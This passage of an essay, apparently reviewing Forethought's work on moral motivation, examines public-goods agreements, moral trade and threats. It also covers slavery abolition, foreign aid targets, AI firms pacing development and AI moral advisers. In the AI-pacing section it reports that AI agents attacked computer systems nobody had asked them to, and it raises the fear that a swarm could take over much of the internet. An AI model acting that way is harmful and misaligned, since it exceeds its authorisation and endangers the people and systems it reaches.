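This is true in the model as long as the motive stays above the threshold. If the 10 billion people cared twice as much about consensium, they would spend $99.75 trillion on it, less than 1% more. If they cared slightly less than half as much, they would spend nothing. Forethought guesses that people might value their private aims a few thousand or a few million times as much as their shared ones, and finds ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. A small city could reach an agreement if the ratio were a few thousand, but even all of humanity today could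 not if it were a few trillion.

The argument gives new importance to the faint motive that weak internalists attribute to everyone who accepts a duty. A binding scheme could turn 10 million such motives into a great deal of help. Amoralists would gain nothing from the scheme and have no reason to vote for it. So if internalism is true, societies that can make binding agreements might benefit from it much more than those that can't.

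### People who spend a fixed share

All of this depends on people spending more on a moral aim when each dollar achieves more. Forethought acknowledges that people today don't seem to behave like that. When they learn that some charities do enormous good per dollar, they very rarely cut their own consumption to give more. They act as if they had set aside a fixed share of their money for giving, which would also explain why people with very different fortunes give a similar few per cent. In that case, Forethought says, an agreement that makes each dollar achieve more won't change how much anyone spends on the aim.

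That depends on what people want a fixed share *of*. Suppose a thousand people have $100,000 each. If one of them wants to give 5% of her own money, she gives $5,000 with or without an agreement. But suppose they all care about the total that everyone gives, g, and each person's satisfaction is 0.95 ln(x) + 0.05 ln(g), where x is the money that person keeps. Without an agreement, each relies on the rest and gives about $5, but with one, each gives $5,000. Christiano's nobles are like this, because they want half of the kingdom's income to go to the peasants but none of them will pay for it alone.

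Agreements can therefore help some people with fixed-share preferences a great deal, though they can't raise the share above 5%. But people who already give thousands of dollars a year without any agreement seem more like the woman who cares about her own share. An agreement might do more to change the behaviour of people who now give nothing.

### Spreading power without an agreement

Forethought argues for sharing power widely, because each person's dollar then brings in more dollars from others. But if people cannot make agreements, sharing power can reduce what they spend on a common aim. Suppose private goods and the shared aim both have diminishing returns, with

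u = √x + 0.1√g

and compare one ruler with a thousand people who own the same total between them.

| Who decides | Share spent on the common aim |
|---|---|
| One ruler | 1% |
| 1,000 people, no agreement | 0.001% |
| 1,000 people, binding agreement | 91% |

The ruler has so much that an extra luxury means little to her, so she gives something toward the common aim. Each of the thousand people is poorer, still wants more for herself, and hopes the others will pay.

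A ruler can even spend more on a shared aim than people who have an agreement. Suppose everyone wants exactly one unit of private goods and would not give it up even if everyone else gave up theirs. If the world contains 1,000 units, a ruler keeps one and spends 999 on the shared aim, while a hundred people keep 100 and spend 900. Forethought found that agreements never reduced spending on shared aims under the preferences it checked, but that spreading power sometimes did. These comparisons assume that the ruler shares the aim, and a ruler who doesn't care about it will spend nothing on it.

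### Why a contract is not enough

In the model with 10 billion people, each person would do even better by breaking the agreement. Someone who kept her $9,900 would lose about 0.00000005 in satisfaction from there being slightly less consensium, and gain 250 from spending the money on herself. Her total would rise from 505 to 755. If everyone did this, each person's total would fall back to 260.

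Governments deal with the problem by forcing people to pay. This means that people are taxed for things they don't want, and a minority may have to fund the majority's aims while its own go unfunded. It would be better if people who shared an aim could fund it among themselves. After an analysis led by Taylor, MacAskill thinks it is quite unclear that very capable AI would help with this. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that one might expect such AI to make it easy, since everyone would gain.

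The obvious device is an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay only if enough others promise too. If the contract requires everyone to sign, nobody can free-ride, because one refusal cancels it. But it is also cancelled if one person fails to sign by mistake. If each person independently signs with a probability of 99.9%, a contract among 1,000 people succeeds about 37% of the time, and one among 10,000 people almost never does.

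A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign can take effect even if some people refuse, but each person may then hope that it takes effect without her. Forethought works through a case with 1,000 people who each value a dollar of consensium at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays $1 toward consensium. With 900 signatories, the result is worth $8 to someone who signed (0.01 × 900 − 1) and $9 to someone who didn't. Signing is better for a person only if exactly 899 others sign, because the contract then takes effect only if she signs too.

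If everyone signs with the same probability, that probability must leave each person indifferent between signing and refusing. Forethought calculates this probability at about 89.5%, slightly below the share of signatures the contract requires, so the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. In a population of 100 million who value consensium at 0.1% of private spending, the contract would succeed 99% of the time. If they valued it at 0.001%, the contract would succeed once in 100,000 attempts, even though each signatory stood to get $900 worth of benefit for $1.

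Another possible outcome is that exactly 900 people sign and the other 100 don't. Each of the 900 then has a reason to sign, because the scheme would collapse without her. But they would have to know who the 900 were, and everyone would rather be among the 100. Somebody could draw the names by lot, but then all 900 would have to sign, and one careless person could wreck the contract.

Forethought considered several improvements. A dominant assurance contract pays signatories a small sum if the scheme fails, but this gives people who expect it to succeed without them no reason to sign. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, but someone has to supply the matching money. The economists Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that, for some classes of voluntary scheme in which people decide only once, none can guarantee that everyone will contribute. A solution may exist among schemes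 with several rounds, in which people could see who had paid before and respond, but Forethought has looked at these less closely.

Future people might also free-ride in a new way, by changing what they value. Suppose a woman expects someone to organise a contract among everyone who cares about consensium. If she first changes her values so that she no longer cares about it, the organiser will see that she would refuse and leave her out. The others will contribute, and she will get what she originally wanted without contributing. But everyone has the same reason to do this, and if they all do it, nobody will be left who wants consensium.

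The organiser could announce in advance that the contract will include everyone who *ever* cared about consensium. The woman would then have no reason to change her values, because doing so would wreck the scheme. This works only if the organiser can check what people used to value and announces the terms before they change. Forethought describes the result as a race between organisers and potential contributors to commit themselves first.

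Removing one's own concern would be worse than ordinary free-riding, because it leaves a person with no concern to act on later. A tax gives people less reason to do this, because they have to pay it regardless of what they value.

Forethought puts little hope in social norms, because social pressure works best in communities of hundreds or thousands, and norms that require the wrong contribution are hard to renegotiate. The Riverside students who followed a classmate in pledging to avoid meat were in groups of about 20. For large populations, Forethought currently favours democratic governments with the power to tax. It warns against futures in which individuals, or millions of independent states, control their own resources and nobody can compel them to contribute.

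### Agreeing to fund the wrong thing

These models don't require the shared aim to be good. People might agree, for example, to punish wrongdoers far too harshly or to leave vast regions of space as empty nature reserves. Forethought considers such aims harmful or worthless, and says it would prefer people to spend the money on themselves. In the 10-billion-person model, people who never reached an agreement would create $96 trillion worth of copies of themselves, who might at least be happy. If consensium turned out to be worthless, everyone would be pleased with the agreement even though it replaced nearly all of those copies with something of no value.

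Forethought doesn't expect this to happen often, because most people's values don't directly oppose each other's. This offers some protection against harmful aims, but much less against worthless ones. If only a narrow range of futures is nearly as good as the best, most aims people might happen to share will lead to futures far worse than the best.

People may also prefer to share an aim with fewer others. Suppose a nationalist values benefits to his own nation a hundred times as much as consensium. An agreement with a billion compatriots to fund the nation is then worth ten times as much to him as an agreement with 10 billion people to fund consensium. Even an agreement among all humans might go wrong in a similar way if it funded societies of happy humans when other kinds of minds could get far more joy from the same resources.

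A weak desire to do whatever is right could be the most widely shared aim of all. Forethought suggests that if moral realism is true, many people might place at least some value on the objectively best use of resources. But they could pool their money for that use, or have a government fund it for them, only if they agreed on what it was, or at least on how to find out.

### Cooperation with people too distant to contact

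Forethought also describes a way of funding shared aims that needs no government, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The universe may be large enough to contain enormous numbers of beings who think much as we do but are too far away for us to affect. If a person's decision is strongly correlated with theirs, then her choosing consensium is evidence that they choose it too, while her choosing self-sims is evidence that they make copies of themselves, which she doesn't value. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news about the world, so she should treat her dollar as if it came with all of theirs. Free-riding then doesn't tempt her, because keeping her money would be evidence that they keep theirs, and even a lone dictator has reason to contribute. The argument works only if the universe contains these beings, their decisions are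 correlated with hers, and they share some of her aims. She must also accept a decision theory on which it matters what her choice indicates as well as what it causes, which many philosophers reject. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree about how large the effect would be. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the idea makes him more optimistic, but that he wouldn't want to rely on such controversial premises. He also worries that the aims most widely shared across civilisations would be things like knowledge and survival, which may be valuable only as means to something else.

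### What a committed minority could obtain

Public agreements on this scale need a very large number of people who care a little. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in a committed minority, which could be as small as one person in a million if its members wanted to devote most of their resources to doing good. They compare this minority to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but could end up with most of the coins, because most owners would rather have his money.

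Moral trade works in the same way. It is an exchange that makes the world better according to at least one party's moral view and no worse according to the other's. Someone who cares about animals could pay a shop to discount its meat alternatives. Or a woman who cares about recycling could agree to stop littering if a man who cares about litter starts to recycle.

The gains from trade could be very large when people want different things. Suppose most people want a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way and care little about the rest of the universe, while a few utilitarians want as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the utilitarians have the other 20 billion or so reachable galaxies. Each group would get almost everything it wanted, even if the utilitarians started with very little. People could also trade because they differ about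 risk, or about how soon they want things. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very advanced AI to help by finding such deals and making unbreakable contracts. Those contracts would make it easier to trust a trading partner, but wouldn't give free-riders a reason to sign.

Some trades don't require dividing territory. One group may care only about bliss and another mostly about wisdom, and both might accept a society whose members are blissful and wise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a hybrid good. Suppose each group owns half of the world's resources, and the hybrid is 90% as good as each group's ideal. If they cooperate, each gets 90% of what it could have had with full control, compared with 50% if each uses its own half separately.

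The minority may also be able to prevent a lot of harm cheaply. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that, with better ways of making deals, people who care about animals could probably pay to end factory farming, though perhaps not all animal farming. Meat eaters don't want animals to suffer, so they would lose little by accepting. The same could be true of digital minds, if their owners would lose little by treating them well and don't particularly want to treat them badly.

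### When everyone wants as much as possible

These gains shrink when both sides have linear preferences and want different things. In the example of bliss and wisdom, both groups would do better keeping their own halves than accepting a hybrid that was only 40% as good as the ideal on each view. Two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are happiest may face this problem. MacAskill guesses that the best experiences on either view are far better than even slightly different ones, so a compromise would be worth little to either person. Similarly, two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

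Even a perfect hybrid can only double what two equal parties get. Forethought points out that a hundredfold gain would require a single good that was nearly ideal on a hundred views, which probably doesn't exist. A moral public good avoids this limit because people give up their separate aims to fund one they already share, and the gains grow with the number who join.

The minority also has to compete with others whose wants are limitless. Suppose altruists with the correct view own 1% of all resources, people with other linear preferences own 9%, and people who would be content with a few nearby stars own 90%. The contented people can trade nearly all of their distant galaxies for nearby stars. If the other two groups obtain these galaxies in proportion to their existing resources, the altruists end up with about 10% of the universe and their rivals with about 90%. Trade has multiplied the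 altruists' share by ten, but if value grows in proportion to resources and the rivals produce little of it, the future will still be far from mostly-great. To reach half, the altruists would have needed to start with about 5%, with their rivals owning another 5%.

### Threats

Someone who is willing to pay to prevent suffering gives other people a reason to threaten to cause it. If animal advocates start paying farmers to close factory farms, a man might announce that he will open an extremely cruel farm unless they pay him too. The advocates may not be able to tell whether he would have opened it anyway. A trade can benefit both parties, but a victim of extortion would have been better off if the extorter had never existed, whether or not she pays.

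MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that threats are his biggest worry about a future of widely shared power and trade. People with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, and if they care about what happens everywhere, an extortionist can threaten many things they value. They could lose most of their resources this way even if nobody carried out a threat.

The outcome would be worse if people carried out their threats. Suppose they spend 99% of the universe's resources on good things and 1% on threatened harms, and that a unit of harm counts for a hundred times as much as a unit of good. The total value is 99 − 100 = −1, slightly worse than an empty universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if executed threats use up even a small but meaningful share of resources, trade makes a mostly-great future likely only on views that subtract harms from goods before applying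 an upper limit, and only if harms don't weigh much more heavily than goods. They think that if people could prevent these threats, trade would fall short only on linear views.

Agreements on shared aims may also attract threats. Forethought notes that a whole group may be easier to threaten if its members all dislike the same thing. It doesn't expect the group to end up worse off overall by the group's own standards, but people who care mainly about preventing suffering would bear more of the risk and get less of the benefit.

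A legal system could forbid extortion, but someone would have to distinguish threats from ordinary hard bargaining. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that all parties would accept such a system or that it would last. They haven't studied the problem in depth, and there is little public research on it, partly because researchers fear that spreading knowledge of the subject would make threats more likely.

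### Who takes part in the bargain

A minority can't trade if it has no power. Suppose one person in a thousand has the correct moral view and the motive to act on it. If ten people chosen at random ruled the world, the chance that at least one belonged to this minority would be about 1%. With a thousand rulers it would be 63%, and with 10,000 it would be nearly 100%. Real rulers would probably do worse than a random sample. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the people who end up with total power, such as Stalin, Hitler and Mao, tend to have terrible characters. He also thinks a person with no equals is less likely to reflect well, since people often improve their values by having to deal with others who can disagree with them.

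Sharing power widely doesn't guarantee that a minority can trade, because a majority can ban what the minority values most. For example, most people might find some strange form of bliss disgusting and ban it everywhere, including in galaxies they will never visit. The case for public agreements therefore conflicts with the case for trade, since a government that can tax 10 billion people to fund what most of them want can also ban what a few of them want to buy. To get the benefits of both, people would need a constitution that let the government tax everyone for shared aims but limited its power to ban what minorities do with the rest of their money.

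Timing also affects what the minority can get. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who are not yet rich may accept a bargain that gives them a comfortable life and little else, because comfort is most of what they want. Once they have it, they will start to care about their linear wants, and the minority will have to offer them much more. This gives altruists a reason to bargain early, although an early bargain could commit them to the wrong things before they have worked out what is best.

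## Slavery, foreign aid and AI development as tests of public agreement

Large groups of people have agreed on single moral conclusions that they could act on only by giving up a lot, though no society has agreed on the whole of morality and then bargained over what to do about it. Many Virginians and Britons in the eighteenth century called slavery wrong, rich countries later accepted a target for aid to poorer ones, and in 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that their industry should slow down. What these people gave up for their professed beliefs ranged from a great deal to almost nothing.

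### Slaveholders who condemned slavery

In January 1773 the Virginia politician Patrick Henry wrote to thank Robert Pleasants, a Quaker merchant, for a book against the slave trade. He called slavery repugnant to humanity, contrary to the Bible and destructive of liberty (*Patrick Henry to Robert Pleasants*, 1773). But he admitted that he had bought slaves himself and kept them because living without them would be inconvenient, and wrote "I will not, I cannot justify it".

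Henry looks a lot like the weak-willed Carla, since he didn't claim to have a better reason for keeping his slaves. But he may have been closer to Ben, and thought that virtue required him to free them but not that this settled what he should do. He was also writing to an opponent of slavery, so he had some reason to sound more ashamed than he felt.

Henry expected that an opportunity to abolish slavery would eventually come. If it didn't come in his lifetime, he wanted his generation to pass on to their descendants, along with their slaves, pity for the slaves and an abhorrence of slavery. Until then, he recommended treating slaves leniently. A donor who always intends to commit next year reasons in much the same way, though in Henry's case the people he enslaved suffered from the delay.

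Milestone Documents' *Patrick Henry*, a commentary on the letter, attributes Henry's inaction to an unwillingness to make the financial sacrifice. That is surely part of the explanation, but Pleasants faced the same kind of sacrifice. According to the letter's entry in SNAC, an archival catalogue, he was a Virginia planter and former enslaver who became an abolitionist and successfully sued for the freedom of more than 400 people. Unlike Henry, he also belonged to a religious community, the Quakers, that was turning against slavery. Henry thought the Quakers' silent meetings had achieved what learned preaching could not, though he added that some Quakers were lukewarm about abolition.

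In 1796 St. George Tucker published a plan to abolish slavery gradually in Virginia. Thomas Jefferson, another Virginia slaveholder who condemned slavery, took no public position on it, according to Monticello (2017), the museum at his former home. In a letter to the same Robert Pleasants, Jefferson argued that enslaved people must be educated before they were freed. He may have sincerely believed this, but it made their freedom depend on an education that slaveholders had little reason to provide.

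### What Britain gave up

Most Britons thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but hardly anyone campaigned against it until the 1780s. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) ask why Britain then did so much to end it. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in Britain's colonies. For decades the Royal Navy hunted slave ships off West Africa, and in 1850 Britain fought a short undeclared war against Brazil to stop it importing slaves. About 5,000 Britons died in the effort, most of them from disease. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the effort cost Britain an average of 1.78% of its national income a year for sixty years.

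| Loss to Britain | Share of national income a year, 1808–67 |
|---|---|
| Slave trading, and supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

These losses add up to 1.95%. Kaufmann and Pape's total of 1.78% is lower by exactly the amount for exports to West Africa. They may have left that amount out to avoid counting it twice. Either way, the government spent only 0.14% of national income on patrols, diplomacy, courts and compensation. Nearly all the rest is money that Britons would have earned or saved if they had gone on trading in slaves, and nobody can estimate that very precisely.

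Many Britons knew abolition would leave them worse off. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to sell fewer goods to Africa. Between 1835 and 1846, duties protecting British colonial sugar cost consumers at least £5 million a year, partly because sugar was more expensive to produce with free workers than with slaves.

In 1846, after the British public grew tired of expensive sugar and the only mass campaign ever to defeat the abolitionists, Parliament began to phase out the extra duties on foreign sugar. Planters in Brazil and Cuba bought more slaves to meet British demand, which made slave voyages more profitable even though British taxpayers were paying the navy to stop them. By the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the peak in the 1780s.

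### Whether conviction or interest drove abolition

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery in the sugar islands was already in decline, and that ending it served British capitalism. If he was right, Britain gave up little that it wanted to keep. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the islands were flourishing when Parliament acted. Kaufmann and Pape, who draw on his figures, report that the British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07. British ships carried about half of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar, a share that had fallen to 15% by 1850.

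Kaufmann and Pape regard the theory of decline as discredited, though some economic historians still defend an economic explanation of abolition. Drescher's evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that Britain was abandoning a failing business. But the people who voted for abolition might still have had selfish reasons, since they might have gained politically from a policy that made the country poorer.

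Many of them did gain. The core of the abolition movement came from Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who worshipped outside the Church of England. The three largest groups made up only about 3.5% of adults in 1807. That year, Parliament's conservatives gave way on the slave trade, partly because they wanted to look responsive to the public and abolition threatened them less than widening the vote. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters were about 21% of voters. The two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart in the elections of 1835 to 1857, so neither could safely ignore Dissenters.

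The Dissenters' own motives were also mixed. Kaufmann and Pape argue that concern for Africans as equals had persuaded Britons that slavery was wrong but had not moved them to act. On their account, Dissenters made the sacrifice because they saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the established Church and the aristocracy that oppressed them at home, and because they feared God would punish England for it. Dissenters liked to quote Jefferson's remark that he trembled for his country when he remembered that God is just.

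Sermons about divine punishment are imperfect evidence of their preachers' motives. A campaigner who cared deeply about the slaves might still have preached about England's punishment because he thought it would persuade his listeners. Showing that the movement needed both kinds of motive is easier than saying which was stronger in any particular Methodist.

Conviction also seems to have mattered inside Parliament. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study of votes on ending the naval patrols, in which Gwee and Tan found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main reason members supported the patrols. This finding and Kaufmann and Pape's explanation could both be right if Dissenting voters helped elect members who believed in the cause.

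Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain because it was the most expensive case they knew of, and they found only one clear example of its kind. Britain's example shows that a country can make a large sacrifice for foreigners, but gives little reason to expect one. Other countries' behaviour was more typical. By 1826 the United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had agreed in principle to end the slave trade, but for years they refused to let British warships search vessels under their flags, or agreed and then backed out, so slavers sailed under whichever flag was safest.

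### The 0.7% target

The United Nations' target for foreign aid, 0.7% of a rich country's national income, is cheap compared with Britain's campaign. The target dates from 1970, according to Focus 2030, an organisation that follows development policy. Only Norway (1.03%), Luxembourg (0.99%), Sweden (0.85%) and Denmark (0.72%) exceeded it in 2025, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The donors in the OECD's aid committee together gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their combined income. At 0.7%, they would have given about $470 billion.

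After half a century, most donors were no closer to the aid target. Kaufmann and Pape put the average for OECD countries at 0.33% between 1975 and 1996, and Norway's at 1.00%. Comparisons with later figures are rough because the OECD has since changed how it counts loans.

In 2025 aid fell by 23.1% after inflation, the largest annual fall on record, although the donors' economies grew by 1.7%. The United States cut aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three quarters of the total fall. Germany cut aid by 17.4%, France by 10.9%, the United Kingdom by 10.8% and Japan by 5.6%. It was the first year that all five of the largest donors cut aid. Emergency humanitarian aid fell by more than a third. In April 2026 the OECD projected that aid would fall by a further 5.8% that year.

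Even these figures may overstate what people give from moral concern. About 13% of the total went on hosting refugees inside the donor countries. Including money from EU institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, more than the $28.1 billion that went to all of the world's least developed countries combined. Ukrainians needed help, but many donors also had an interest in Ukraine's survival.

The gap between 0.7% and 0.26% is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it looks, because governments accepted the target but their citizens mostly never voted on it. Some members of the committee have not set a national target for aid as a share of income. Someone might also support the 0.7% target in principle but think her own government wastes the money. The gap is therefore much better evidence of how little a diplomatic agreement can achieve by itself than of how far sincere moral beliefs motivate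 people.

A shared target may also lead people to compare their country with the wrong ones. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that when states act together, each starts to wonder whether it is doing more than its share. A government that gives 0.4% falls well short of the UN target, but it can truthfully tell voters that it gives more than average. Britain's isolation may have had the opposite effect in the nineteenth century, because its politicians came to treat ending the slave trade as a matter of national pride.

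### AI companies that want to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a slowdown in AI development (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and progress had become drastically faster. The other was that earlier that summer a swarm of AI agents from Anthropic's rival OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

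Amodei's plan had three steps. Every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei argued that some coordination between companies would need government support because it raises legal difficulties.

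Amodei's rivals were encouraging but promised less than he did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI replied that Amodei was right. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Another article in the same magazine, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

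Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with five elements, including independent audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* describes what Anthropic would do in the meantime.

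| Measure | What Amodei wants for the whole industry | What Anthropic has done alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Access like an employee's at every leading company | Began working with evaluators from METR, a nonprofit |
| Wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days | 14 days |
| Slower progress | Limits set by companies and governments together | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

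The second row shows unusually clearly how much less a company will do alone than it says everyone should do. Anthropic's 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to impose. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's wait hopelessly inadequate. If self-improving AI goes through six more generations of models, as he supposes, a 14-day wait for each one would add 84 days, while the proposed law would add about 12 to 18 months.

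Even the voluntary measures are hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original date for training the next model and won't see when training starts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the companies for letting evaluators in, but writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

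Anthropic probably did sacrifice something through some of its restraint. Tech Trenches, though very critical, notes that the company had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the prospectus, the company also warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. But Anthropic kept selling new models throughout the autumn. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

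None of these statements is good evidence of moral belief. Amodei appeals to the good of humanity, but a catastrophe would also hurt his company, and a law that slowed everyone would keep it from falling behind. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, so restraint can help the company recruit. The company also listed its shares in November. A person can have all these reasons at once, and an outsider can't tell how he would behave without the selfish ones.

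The disagreement is also partly about facts. Someone who thinks current AI is safe enough can keep building it without any weakness of will. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, so his position depends in part on what rivals do. But he also thinks that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would not, competition isn't the only reason Anthropic keeps building AI.

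### Why Britain did more

Cost alone can't explain these differences. Britain gave up a larger share of its income than the aid target requires, and most donors still miss the target. But the British government itself spent less than donors do now (0.14% of national income compared with 0.26%). Most of Britain's loss came from business that the law no longer allowed, and a finance minister couldn't recover that by cutting spending. Governments can cut aid in each year's budget.

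Law also made it easier to act on moral doubts. After 1807, a Liverpool merchant with doubts about the slave trade could stay out of it without losing profits to less scrupulous rivals. Amodei wants a law on AI partly for this reason, and writes that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves completely. No comparable law compels a country to give foreign aid. Law can also work against a moral belief. In Virginia it protected slavery, as Henry complained, and when Parliament freed Britain's slaves it paid £20 million to their owners. Most leading abolitionists objected that nobody could rightfully own a person.

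The Dissenters show how much a small, organised group can do if it cares about one issue more than any other. They didn't have to convert the whole country, because politicians needed their votes. Supporters of foreign aid could do the same in principle, but no party has a reason to promise more aid to win the vote of someone who wants a bit more aid and much lower taxes. In AI, skilled employees may have some of this power, since companies compete to hire them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then usually become more interested in it.

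Enslaved people could also act for themselves, at terrible risk. Slaves in Jamaica revolted in 1831, and the planters' militias killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches. This violence disgusted much of the British public. When Parliament made freed slaves keep working for their old masters as "apprentices", many resisted, and after a new campaign Britain ended the scheme two years early. People who depend on foreign aid have much less power over donors. They can't vote in donor countries' elections, and their refusal to cooperate would do those countries very little harm.

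AI differs from slavery and foreign aid because it might harm many citizens of the countries that build it, including the builders. That gives them a selfish reason to support safety rules, whereas British sugar buyers had no such reason to support abolition. Self-interest doesn't protect later generations, who can't vote, and it may be weak even among the living if they don't believe the warnings.

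Britain's experience is only limited encouragement for an AI company that wants to go first. When Britain left the slave trade, other nations took over much of the business. From 1811 to 1850 they still shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic every decade, about two thirds of the number who had arrived in the 1790s. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with eventually ending about 80% of the trade, but it did so by paying, threatening and sometimes attacking the countries that continued. An AI company that sets an example can't use military force to make its rivals follow it.

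## How AI advisers and agents change what people do

William MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that people already ask AI systems how they should act, and he expects people to hand more and more of their decisions to AI. The weak-willed Carla already knows what she ought to do about her holiday, so even if she could one day discuss it with an AI that reasons better than any philosopher, it isn't obvious how the better reasoning would help her.

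### Whether better reasoning is enough

Philosophers debated this gap in connection with drugs and genes before they turned to AI. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) wanted scientists to look for biological ways of making people fairer and more altruistic, because modern weapons could allow a few malicious people to end all life on Earth. Teachers have tried to improve people since Confucius and Socrates, but morals have advanced far less than technology. Persson and Savulescu suggest this is because people must want to do right strongly enough to overcome selfishness and prejudice, and teaching them what is right may not make them want to do it.

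They were replying to the philosopher John Harris, who argued in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) that the only reliable ways to improve people morally are upbringing, education and whatever makes them think better in general. He gives the example of racism, which, unlike an aversion to spiders, also involves false beliefs that education can correct. A drug that dulled a racist's aversions might also dull some that morality needs, such as a horror of torturers.

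Harris admits that people are very bad at doing what they know they should. But he thinks freedom lies in the gap between knowing and doing, and that there is no virtue in doing what one cannot avoid. Persson and Savulescu answer that a stronger motive needn't make anyone less free. A kind woman may be unable to bring herself to hurt a child, and nobody thinks she is less free than a cruel one.

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, address Harris's later claim that someone who feels little for the global poor needs only to know what is right and that he ought to do it. Harris allowed that weakness of will is a problem, but thought it called for something like "stiffening the sinews" and not for moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu reply that this can only mean strengthening the motive, which is what they had proposed. Harris (2016) responded the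 same year in *Moral Blindness*, where he distinguishes improving morality from simply making people more motivated to be moral.

Persson and Savulescu are right about Carla, but Harris's remedy suits Ben better, because Ben may have reasoned badly when he put his holiday first. A stronger motive also can't correct a mistaken belief. Persson and Savulescu accept that people feel more sympathy for suffering they can see than for suffering far away, so a drug that only increased sympathy might lead them to give more money to the local dogs' home.

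Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe an AI that would judge consistently and without passion or self-interest, while taking account of the user's own principles. It would mostly supply knowledge, which Savulescu had argued six years earlier isn't enough. It could show Ben that his principles commit him to giving. It would have little to tell Carla, although it could remind her at the right moment. Harris observes that people often fail to be good because other purposes take up most of their attention, and an adviser could help with that.

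Other philosophers want advisers to do more than deliver verdicts. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that advisers improve people's motives by inspiring them rather than merely telling them how to act. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* recommends a more Socratic assistant, arguing that nobody can strengthen a person's morality without taking her autonomy seriously. *AI Moral Enhancement* objects to treating AI as an oracle at all, because people have so far improved morally by arguing with one another. A private adviser on a phone also can't set a public example the way the Riverside student did by standing up to pledge.

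An adviser might still change what people do without changing what they are like. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that AI makes it easier to act as if one were more intelligent than to become so. AI could also make it easier to act as if one were good than to become good. A citizen who gives £3,000 because her adviser told her to helps the poor as much as anyone else who gives that amount, but only as long as she keeps consulting the adviser and following its advice.

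### Choosing an adviser who agrees

Much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. Two people may differ over whether to legalise euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and AI could help them settle what the consequences would be. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person will eventually be able to run billions of simulations of themselves, each reflecting for millions of years, but they doubt that people will use this ability to question their own aims. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook to help them carry it out, and hardly any hire someone to explain why their values are fundamentally wrong.

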